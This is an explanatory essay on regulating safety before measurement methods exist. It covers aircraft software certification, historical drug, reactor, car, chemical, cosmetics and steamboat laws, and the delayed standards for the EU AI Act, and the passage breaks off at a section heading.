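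In the roadmap, the Commission commits to asking ECHA this year to accept new animal tests only as a last resort. It also promises a report by the end of 2027 on which replacements regulators need most, and legal changes by the end of 2029 to bring in methods that are already available. Work on a new way of judging long-term toxicity is to start at once, but the Commission lists it as a long-term action. Unlike the 2003 directive, the roadmap sets no deadline for ending the remaining animal tests.

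## Aircraft software and failure rates that cannot be tested

Aviation regulators want the computers that control an airliner to cause a catastrophe less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can run a test long enough to confirm that a program is this reliable, and such a measurement may never become possible. Manufacturers have nevertheless sold airliners flown through software since the 1980s, because regulators accept evidence about how a program was written and checked instead of a measured failure rate.

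### Where one in a billion came from

US rules for large aircraft require any catastrophic system failure to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives manufacturers an accepted way to comply, defines this as a probability of about one in a billion (10<sup>−9</sup>) per flight hour.

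The figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators thought that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the risk from every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

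10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>

The FAA adopted this approach in its 1982 guidance. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the rule itself, mainly to deal with hidden faults that become dangerous when something else breaks, but the guidance still uses one in a billion. The agency treats the number as an aid to judgement, so a manufacturer that meets it on paper can still fail to comply if experience shows that the failure happens. With rare exceptions, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however small its calculated probability.

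The target is less extreme than it sounds. If a failure were just rare enough to meet it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of suffering that failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems that could fail.

### Why software broke the method

Engineers can show that a set of physical parts meets this target without testing for a billion hours. They test each part for thousands of hours and combine the results in fault trees, which reactor analysts also use. If an aircraft needs only one of its three pumps, and each fails once in 1,000 hours for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is one in a billion.

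Three computers that run the same program do not protect against a fault in that program. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear. The software fails when a flight produces an input it handles wrongly, and because all three computers receive that input, they all produce the same error.

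Engineers also cannot build a margin of safety into software as they do into a wing. A wing that survives 150 per cent of the greatest expected load will survive 100 per cent, but a program that works at 1,000 feet and 1,002 feet might fail at 1,001. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that replacing the program with equally complex circuits would not help, because the difficulty comes from mistakes in a complicated design.

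### Three billion hours

The most direct way to measure a program's failure rate is to run it and count the failures. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that a program with rate λ would get through it only 5 per cent of the time:

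e<sup>−λT</sup> = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines would need 34 years. The test inputs would also have to match real flights, and a single failure would make the test much longer. The computer scientist Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, considers random testing feasible only for failure rates down to about one in 10,000 uses.

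Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking how an observer's beliefs should change. Someone who knows nothing about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours, an observer must either watch it run for a billion hours without failing or have been nearly convinced of its reliability at the start.

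Repairing a program each time it fails does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used data from an experiment in which researchers had removed the bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. By extending that trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reduce its risk of failure on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. The estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming, generously, that the trend continued that far.

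Testing improves reliability more and more slowly because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

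### Why several versions do not rescue the claim

Software engineers have tried to copy the redundancy that works for pumps. Three teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the aircraft uses the output that at least two of the programs agree on. If each program failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, even though nobody had tested any version for anywhere near that long.

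John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if they failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected that assumption with 99 per cent confidence.

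One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so versions can fail together even if the programmers did not copy one another. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails only on a random tenth of those. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were unrelated, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but in this example they do so once in 10,000.

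Several versions are still usually more reliable than one, but nobody can establish how much more reliable without measuring how often they fail together. Those joint failures must be about as rare as the failures allowed for the whole system. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions failed independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

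Mathematical proof can show that a program matches a written description, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the description may not match the real world.

### What DO-178 asks for instead

The one-in-a-billion target is a performance standard without a test method for software. The FAA accepts that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, and lets manufacturers use *development assurance*, a planned series of checks meant to catch errors as a system is designed and built.

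The checks for software are in DO-178, guidance that RTCA, an American aviation standards body, first issued in 1982. RTCA and its European counterpart published the current edition, DO-178C, in December 2011, according to *Explicate ‘78* (Holloway, 2015). The drafters considered setting numerical limits on software errors but gave up the idea because they did not think any existing method could estimate the probability of such errors reliably enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's unkind paraphrase of this position, regulators require a very low failure probability, but because nobody can prove that the software achieves it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

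DO-178 grades software by the harm its failure could cause. The table combines the FAA's probability limits with the number of objectives at each level. The objective counts come from *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014).

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
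|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10<sup>−9</sup> | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10<sup>−7</sup> | B | 69 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10<sup>−5</sup> | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | about 10<sup>−3</sup> | D | 26 |
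| No effect on safety | no limit | E | none |

DO-178's objectives concern plans, reviews, tests and records. For example, a company must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. People independent of the developers must do some of the checking. A company may propose a different method to the FAA, but it must show that the method serves the purpose of the objective it replaces, and DO-178 often does not state that purpose.

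One objective at Level A is a form of testing called *modified condition/decision coverage*. Suppose a program may raise the panels that slow an aircraft after landing only if the wheels are carrying weight or spinning, and the engines are idling. Testers must show that each of these three conditions can change the result by itself while the other two stay the same. Four tests are enough:

| Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Engines idling | Panels rise |
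|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |

The first two rows differ only in the weight on the wheels, the second and third only in whether the wheels are spinning, and the first and last only in the engines. Testing every combination would take eight tests. For a decision with ten conditions, testing every combination would take 1,024 tests, while this method may need only 11.

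Testers must derive these tests from the written requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that this also forces a company to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. The method is reproducible, but it measures how thoroughly a company has tested its program, and a passing result cannot be converted into failures per hour.

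Britain's nuclear regulators dealt with the same problem by limiting how much anyone could rely on critical software. Under this interim rule, set out in draft guidance in 1991, a plant's safety analysis could not assume that such software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a reactor needed better protection, its designers had to add a separate safety system. Aviation regulators also require backups, but they let manufacturers put software where its failure could destroy the aircraft.

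### A good record with an uncertain cause

Rushby found that, up to 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error, though there had been one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. Software had also prevented many deaths by warning pilots of high ground. These warnings had largely eliminated crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into a mountain, a type of accident that once caused half of all aviation deaths.

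According to incident reports and anecdotal evidence, essentially all flight software failures came from wrong requirements rather than programming errors. This suggests that DO-178 does well at its main task of making code match its requirements. But Rushby concluded that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". Investigators study every accident, designs change slowly, and the few companies involved have long experience. Any of these could explain much of the record. Every airliner maker follows broadly the same process, so researchers have no control group, and companies do not publish their internal data.

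Rushby also doubted that the record showed a failure rate of one in a billion. The software involved in the known incidents had flown far less than a billion hours, so the overall rate might be one in ten million or worse. But most of those failures were not catastrophic, so the estimate does not show that manufacturers missed the target.

It is also unclear why 71 objectives should make a program fail less often than 62. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that extra checks make it more likely that a program has no dangerous faults at all. If that probability is p, and a faulty program fails on any one flight with probability q, the chance of n flights without a failure is:

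p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

Only the second part shrinks as the number of flights grows. If the checks justify 99 per cent confidence that a program has no faults, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that it will never fail, however long the fleet flies.

This is the best available explanation of how the process could support the target, but someone still has to estimate p. The three researchers proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved programs they would expect ever to fail, or counting programs with long, clean records. The first method relies on expert opinion, and the second on past programs resembling the new one. The researchers also wanted protection in case the program did have faults. Flight tests may supply only about 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type may make hundreds of millions. They argued that regulators initially need only enough confidence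 for the first six months of a small fleet, and that those months of carrying passengers then provide test evidence for the next six.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but people then had to trust the simulator and the program that checked the results. Littlewood and Strigini called it a missed opportunity that the industry had not recorded how well its recommended practices worked. Others had cited their 1993 argument to defend DO-178, reasoning that regulators were right not to demand an impossible proof. The pair replied that if a calculation shows little ground for confidence, the public should know that before the system enters service.

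### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had installed a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

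The program did what Boeing had specified. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. The ban on single faults covers only catastrophic failures, so this rating allowed a design that depended on one sensor. More thorough testing of the code against its requirements would not have revealed the mistake.

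The crashes also raised doubts about the FAA's heavy reliance on checks by engineers whom it approves but who work for the manufacturers. Rushby had noted in 2011 that this arrangement could look like a "fox guarding the henhouse", although such engineers may know a system better than any outsider.

Congress changed the certification law in 2020. Following its instructions, the FAA issued guidance in 2024 that puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots must respond. But the agency still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If specialists judge that pilots will notice a failure and have time to deal with it, a manufacturer may assume that the pilots will respond correctly. The specialists may need to confirm their judgement in a simulator. A catastrophic failure rate can therefore depend on unmeasured human behaviour as well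 as on software that nobody can test for long enough.

### Machine-learned components

DO-178 is designed for code that people write to meet written requirements. With machine learning, engineers building a neural network to find a runway in a camera image instead adjust a very large number of numerical settings until the network gives the right answers on labelled examples. Reviewers can't trace individual settings to a requirement. The coverage test for Level A also loses most of its value. The network's code mainly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single image can exercise almost all of it while showing little about how the network will handle other images.

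The earlier arithmetic also applies to testing on more images. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a network errs on fewer than one image in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent images without a mistake. For fewer than one in a billion, they need about 3 billion. Neighbouring frames from the same landing are not independent, because they are nearly identical.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes *learned* systems, whose behaviour engineers fix before approval, from *learning* systems, which keep changing in service. Engineers can at least test a fixed network in the form in which it will fly. The agency plans to gain experience with lower-risk uses before it considers more critical ones.

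The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in writing detailed requirements. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. It builds on what EASA calls *learning assurance*. A company defines the conditions in which a component will operate, shows that its data represent those conditions, and tests the trained model on data it did not learn from. For the runway detector, this would mean collecting images at night, in rain and at unfamiliar airports.

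These steps replace some of the evidence that DO-178 can no longer provide, but the new evidence is again mostly about process. Nobody has shown that a data set covering the expected conditions well also predicts failures as rare as one in a billion.

Another option is to limit the effects of a mistake. Rushby described simple monitoring programs that check whether a complex system is breaking a basic safety rule and, if so, make the rest of the aircraft ignore that system. For example, an ordinary program developed under DO-178 could compare the runway detector's position estimate with satellite navigation and reject the estimate if the two disagreed. This works only where a simple program can recognize a dangerous answer, and engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write such a program.

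## Did the laws create the science? The cases compared

The table compares the six cases. Chemicals have two rows because American and European law placed the burden of proof on different sides. The waiting time runs from the mandate to the first method a regulator could apply to individual products.

| Case | Mandate | Method at that date | Burden of proof | Interim rule | Years until a usable method | Main source of the method |
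|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1962 | Controlled trial known to researchers, rare in companies' evidence | Maker | Expert panels judged older drugs | 8, to an enforceable definition | Universities and public research bodies |
| Reactors | 1954 | No credible way to calculate accident risk | Applicant, but with no duty to supply a probability | Distance, an imagined worst accident, several barriers | 21 to a full calculation, 44 to guidance on using one for licence changes | Missile engineering, extended by the regulator's own study |
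| Cars | 1966 | Dummies too loosely specified to give matching results | Regulator | Existing industry and government purchasing standards | 7 | General Motors, partly to meet the regulator's needs |
| Chemicals, US | 1976 | Animal and bacterial tests available | Regulator | Predictions from similar molecules | 0, but companies tested few chemicals | Toxicology laboratories |
| Chemicals, EU | 2006 | Most tests already standardized | Maker | Read-across and other substitutes | 0 for most effects | OECD guidelines |
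| Cosmetics | 2003 | Few replacements for animal tests, none in sight for long-term harm | Maker | New foreign animal tests until 2013, older data after that | 18 for skin allergy, none yet for long-term harm | Cosmetics and consumer goods companies |
| Aircraft software | 1982 (guidance) | No way to confirm one failure in a billion hours | Maker | Checks on how a company writes its software | None after 44 | None |

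A law can be credited with a test method only if a traceable link connects the two and no outside cause explains the change better. By that standard, the six laws produced little new basic science and did more to make companies use what researchers already knew. They also helped turn crash dummies and skin allergy tests from research tools into tools that give similar results in different laboratories.

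### Four outcomes

The drug law spread and standardized a known method, the controlled trial, which academic medicine had developed and drug companies had largely ignored.

Under the car safety law, the road safety agency NHTSA obtained an instrument built to its specification, the Hybrid II dummy of 1973. The law is connected to the dummy through funding as well as a court order, since the dummy maker Humanetics reports that NHTSA sponsored the improvements that went into it. The court's ruling also had a lasting effect on how NHTSA approves dummies. *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, a 2005 paper by three of the agency's engineers (Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly), describes the procedure. NHTSA takes several dummies apart, measures each piece against the drawings, and makes sure that no patent or trade secret prevents others from building the same design. It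 then tests whether the dummies survive repeated crashes, give consistent readings and respond like a human body. One instrumented lower leg had no calibration test, so NHTSA wrote one. It struck legs from several manufacturers three times each and set the acceptable range at 10 per cent either side of the average reading.

Regulators got a method for analyzing reactor safety late, and largely from outside the nuclear field. The NRC says that by 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault-tree tools that analysts could apply to reactors. Environmental law and political pressure did more than the licensing duty to make the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) use them.

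In aircraft software, process evidence took the place of measurement, and nobody can convert that evidence into a failure rate.

European chemicals law belongs with the drug law, because it made companies gather results from tests that the OECD had standardized years earlier. The American chemicals law of 1976 fits none of the four outcomes, because tests existed but, for most chemicals, companies either did not run them or did not submit the results. The cosmetics ban had a mixed outcome. For skin allergy it resembles the car law, since companies developed new tests and an official centre checked that laboratories could reproduce the results. For long-term toxicity it left a gap like the one in aircraft software. An aircraft manufacturer can still sell its product on process evidence, but a cosmetics company with no lawful way to show that a new ingredient is safe cannot sell it.

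### What made the difference

Comparing the six cases cannot show which features of a law matter, because the cases differ in many ways at once. The history of a single laboratory test allows a closer comparison. In the 1970s Bruce Ames of the University of California, Berkeley, developed a test that exposes salmonella bacteria to a chemical to see whether it causes mutations, a warning sign that the chemical may cause cancer. The Ames test cost $1,000 to $2,000, while a chemical industry spokesman had told the Senate in 1971 that animal tests could cost $200,000 and delay a product by three or four years.

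The historian Angela Creager's *To Test or Not to Test* (2021) describes how companies' use of such tests varied with the law. Industry scientists told her that drug makers, who had to prove their products safe, ran them routinely. Makers of industrial chemicals did not have to prove safety, and a congressional analyst reported in 1983 that only 17 per cent of their notices about new chemicals included mutation test results. The analyst did not think cost was the reason. A positive result could give the EPA grounds to demand more expensive tests, which is the kind of incentive for ignorance that Wendy Wagner described. Creager also cites a study in which 7 per cent of marketed drugs tested positive for mutations, compared with 20 per cent of commercial chemicals.

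This contrast might reflect the products rather than the law, since people swallow drugs and drug makers fear lawsuits. Pesticides make that explanation less likely. The EPA regulated them too, but pesticide makers had to supply data before they could sell their products, and they supplied it.

The American chemicals law does not fit another possible explanation, that legislators place the burden of proof on sellers only where good tests already exist. The first draft, written by White House advisers in 1970, required companies to test new chemicals before selling them. Commerce Department lawyers removed the requirement before the bill reached Congress, and the Senate put it back. The final compromise with industry omitted the requirement, although the Ames test had by then made screening cheap.

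The burden of proof may have affected what regulators learned more than what companies knew. *Science* magazine reported in the 1970s that chemical companies were already using the Ames test routinely on potential products, and Creager cannot say how often data are missing because companies ran no tests rather than because they did not report the results. The burden of proof also does not by itself produce a way to measure risk. Reactor and aircraft companies bore it for decades without measuring the risk they had to address, while NHTSA, which had to supply its own test, had a usable crash-test dummy within seven years.

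Deadlines worked only where researchers understood the harm well enough to build a test. The cosmetics ban set the same date for skin allergy and long-term toxicity, and mostly the same companies and laboratories worked on both, so the difference in results probably comes from the biology. A deadline can fail even for a clerical task. Congress gave the EPA a year to list the chemicals on sale, but the list appeared in June 1979, well over a year late.

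A laboratory or research budget helped regulators who knew what to measure. NHTSA could buy dummies and run crash tests with them. The AEC had national laboratories from the start, but the 1957 accident study that one of them produced gave no reliable probability of an accident. The FDA knew less about good trials in the early 1960s than university researchers did, but it could still enforce their standards.

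Court rulings increased the pressure for better methods in some cases and reduced it in others. The rulings on the antibiotic Panalba and on crash dummies made a company's sales or an agency's rule depend on better evidence. The Supreme Court's 1961 reactor decision removed some of the pressure for a better method by letting the AEC postpone its full safety finding. After judges struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, Creager reports, the head of the agency chose not to appeal, which shows that a court's demand for better evidence can end a regulation instead of improving a test.

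Frequent, visible harm looks more important than any of these, because researchers can check a method against it. Engineers could compare dummy readings with injuries from real crashes. Doctors can see whether patients recover, and developers of skin allergy tests had decades of results from human volunteers. Researchers had no comparable record for reactor disasters, catastrophic software failures or cancers caused by a particular industrial chemical. But frequent harm does not guarantee a good law or a good test, as the early history of steamboats shows.

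### Steamboat boilers, where research came first

Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed an estimated 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Steamboat boilers are a rough control for the six cases because the federal government paid for research before it regulated them. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines in 1824 but dropped the matter, with almost no information available about engines or boilers.

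In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the House told the Treasury to investigate. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the Treasury then funded the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, in what historians regard as the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments and blew up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water inside a boiler could split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

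Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the boilers of the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, points out that Congress did not define "safe", so each inspector chose their own standard. The inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 a visit that boat owners paid them. The Franklin Institute's findings had influenced Congress but were little known on the rivers, partly because the printer had made only 500 copies. They reached a wider public in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

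The second law came in August 1852, 33 days after the wreck of the Henry Clay killed at least 70 people on the Hudson. This time Congress specified a test. Once a year, an inspector had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure, which the law capped at 110 pounds per square inch. A weak boiler would probably leak or split during the inspection instead of on a voyage. The law also required boilermakers to use iron plates stamped by quality, made engineers and pilots get licences, and transferred the cost of inspection to the government.

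Langlois and colleagues tested whether either law worked by comparing explosions on the western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The rate fell by roughly 90 per cent between the mid-1820s and 1852, as boilermakers and crews improved their equipment and practice. The 1838 law had no detectable effect on that trend, but the rate dropped sharply after the 1852 law. Based on their figures, there would have been about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier pattern had continued, compared with the 47 that occurred.

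Some of that improvement may have come from equipment that spread shortly before 1852, such as a pump that supplied boilers with water while a boat was docked. The researchers' statistical model also shows a drop if they date the change to 1854 or 1856, though the 1852 law fits better.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have improved safety more than federal rules did. Their model contains no measure of research, so it cannot test this idea. The Franklin Institute's findings hardly reached the rivers before 1849, when most of the long decline had already happened. More likely, the research had limited practical effect until Congress specified a test and paid people to carry it out, much as drug companies left the controlled trial to academics until the FDA could enforce it.

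The 1852 law also encouraged invention. It required steam gauges, and inventors received about 30 patents for them between 1850 and 1860, up from almost none before 1850. But the Treasury also introduced the controversial Evans Patent Safety Guard under the law, which Bernhardt (2008) describes in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service.

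### Questions that science can ask but not answer

A boiler inspector could learn something useful in an afternoon, but some safety laws depend on facts that nobody can establish by experiment. Weinberg called questions about such facts "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972).

One of his examples is the effect of low doses of radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirem, close to the yearly limit for groups of the public at the time, would raise the rate by half of 1 per cent. Detecting so small a rise with 95 per cent confidence would take about 8 billion mice. Even at 60 per cent confidence it would take 195 million, which is still impossible in practice. His other main example, the chance of a reactor disaster, raises the same difficulty.

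Weinberg also applied the term to predictions about how a particular person will behave, because people vary too much for precise forecasts. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to the 737 MAX's faulty software was close to such a prediction. Weinberg also included value judgements, such as which branch of science deserves more money.

Weinberg wanted experiment and criticism by other scientists to settle whatever they could, but he did not conclude that regulators should wait. For the remaining questions of fact, he preferred formal hearings where experts with opposing views would be cross-examined, and he left choices of value to politics. He thought scientists had a particular duty to say where their knowledge ended, and that both sides of the dispute over low-level radiation had failed in it because neither would admit that the question was unresolvable. Engineers could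 also make an unanswerable question less urgent. Reactor designers had cut routine emissions to a hundredth or less of the original limit, so regulators could lower the limit without first learning exactly how much harm the old one would have done.

A letter to *Minerva*, which had published the article, accepted the idea but asked for a further distinction. The letter, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, separates questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. This matters for legislators because a law may speed up work on a problem that is only unsolved. Enough tests could always have shown whether two dummies give matching readings. It may also become possible to assess long-term toxicity without animals, though nobody knows when. The failure rate of critical aircraft software seems much closer to Weinberg's example of the mice, because testing it directly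 would take far too long.

The question of reactor risk has become partly answerable as experience has accumulated. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* uses the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The accident at Three Mile Island happened after reactors of that general type had run for about 700 reactor-years. On the study's estimate, the chance of a melt that soon was about 3.4 per cent. The essay attributes most of the discrepancy to differences between that reactor and the two plants in the study. Reactors of the same type then ran for another 1,500 reactor-years without a melt. If the true rate were one in 1,000, or 20 times the study's estimate, the chance of such a run would be e<sup>−1.5</sup>, about 22 per cent. The record therefore gave some reassurance but could not rule out a rate that high.

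Weinberg calculated that if 500 reactors ran until 2000 without another meltdown, one could be 95 per cent confident that the meltdown rate was no higher than one in 3,000. Experience would help much less in estimating how many cancers an accident causes among people who receive small doses, because the same problem arises there as with the mice. A regulator can therefore have a fairly good estimate of how often accidents happen but a poor estimate of the harm they do.

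### Objections to the comparison

The table leaves out short-lived or abandoned laws. All six regimes lasted long enough for somebody to write their history, and a regime that lasts has more time to acquire a method. Wellock warns that the later success of reactor risk assessment has given its histories "a narrative of inevitability" that obscures decades of failed attempts. Among the missing laws are Britain's nineteenth-century Red Flag Acts, which made someone walk ahead of self-propelled road vehicles. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* classes them as regulation that caused unintended harm.

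The six cases therefore cannot show how often a premature law leads to a test method. They are better evidence for narrower comparisons, such as drugs with industrial chemicals or skin allergy with long-term toxicity. A regime's survival does not explain why the same cheap test was routine in one industry and rare in another.

The science might also have come without the laws. This objection is largely right for reactors. Garrick's *PRA-based risk management* lists early work on quantitative reactor safety by E. Siddall in Canada, F. R. Farmer in Britain and several American companies. The objection is partly right for cars, because the first dummies made specifically for the car industry date from 1966, the year of the Act, and GM had built the predecessor of the Hybrid II by 1971, though it was not a common legal standard.

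A law can still be valuable if it only brings a method into use sooner. The steamboat figures allow a rough estimate of how much sooner. In the projection by Langlois and colleagues, the explosion rate without the 1852 law falls by about 12 per cent a year between 1853 and 1860. At that pace, it would have reached the actual average for those years in about 1863. On this estimate, the law brought the improvement forward by up to a decade. Nobody has a comparable series for controlled trials or crash dummies, so the gain from the later laws is much harder to judge.

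Delay does harm whether a law comes early or late. Companies cannot sell useful products while they collect the required evidence, which was the main complaint against the drug law. Weinberg observed that American reactors had become "loaded down with safety system added to safety system", although he thought the emphasis on safety was an advantage overall.

People can also die while regulators wait for better evidence. *Regulatory Parallels to Daubert* (Neff and Goldman, 2005) argues that demands for ever more documentation, review and "sound science" have produced unreasonable standards of evidence and delayed protection of public health. On the western rivers, boiler explosions killed 1,557 people between 1839 and 1852, according to data used by Langlois and colleagues. If Congress had required the 1852 tests and licences in 1838, and deaths had fallen in the same proportion as explosions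 later did, about 1,000 of them would have lived. Congress already had the results of the boiler experiments when it passed the weaker 1838 law.

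## AI safety law and the state of AI testing in 2026

The European Union, California and New York now have laws that require AI developers to manage dangers they can only partly measure. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the broadest of them. It regulates *high-risk* systems, meaning AI used where a mistake can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates borrowers or assists in robotic surgery. Separate rules cover *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which people can use for many kinds of tasks.

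### European standards that missed their deadlines

Under the Act, the risk that remains in a high-risk system must be "acceptable" and its accuracy "appropriate". Legislators left the details to *harmonised standards*, technical documents that the Commission requests from European standards bodies and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must presume that a system built to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, which shows that the legislators knew some measurements were missing.

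A company can show compliance without a standard, but the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith describes that route as more complex and costly. For most high-risk uses, the company checks its own system whether or not a standard exists. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, the company must bring in an outside assessor if there is no standard.

In May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these documents by April 2025. They missed that deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) called the subject "technically complex and novel" and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which they also missed. The drafting committee seems to have been working to a different date, because its September 2025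 presentation to EU governments, *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives the new deadline as August 2026.

Missing science explains only part of the delay. The committee attributed the delay partly to the standards being highly complex and the first of their kind, but it also described ordinary committee problems. Participants from more than 20 countries had to agree, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

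In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. A small group would complete six of the most delayed drafts, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that several committee members had warned this could undermine consensus.

The EU then postponed the duties. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities to oversee the rules. Duties for uses such as recruitment and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these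 duties would have applied.

Sources disagree about when legislators adopted the regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May. But a document from the Council of the EU (2026) records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July.

In the Chrysler ruling, a US court tied the air bag deadline to a finished dummy specification. The Commission proposed something similar for AI in November 2025. The duties would begin only after it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. Parliament and the Council fixed those dates instead, so if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid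 delays to technical standards* reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting interim guidance in case they were not ready. The Commission had first mentioned "alternative solutions" two years before April 2027, as *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet, 2025) reported.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU has only given itself more time, because the demands on high-risk systems were excessive from the start. The extra time should help a committee short of experienced drafters, but it will help less if nobody knows how to measure what the law requires.

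### The first standard

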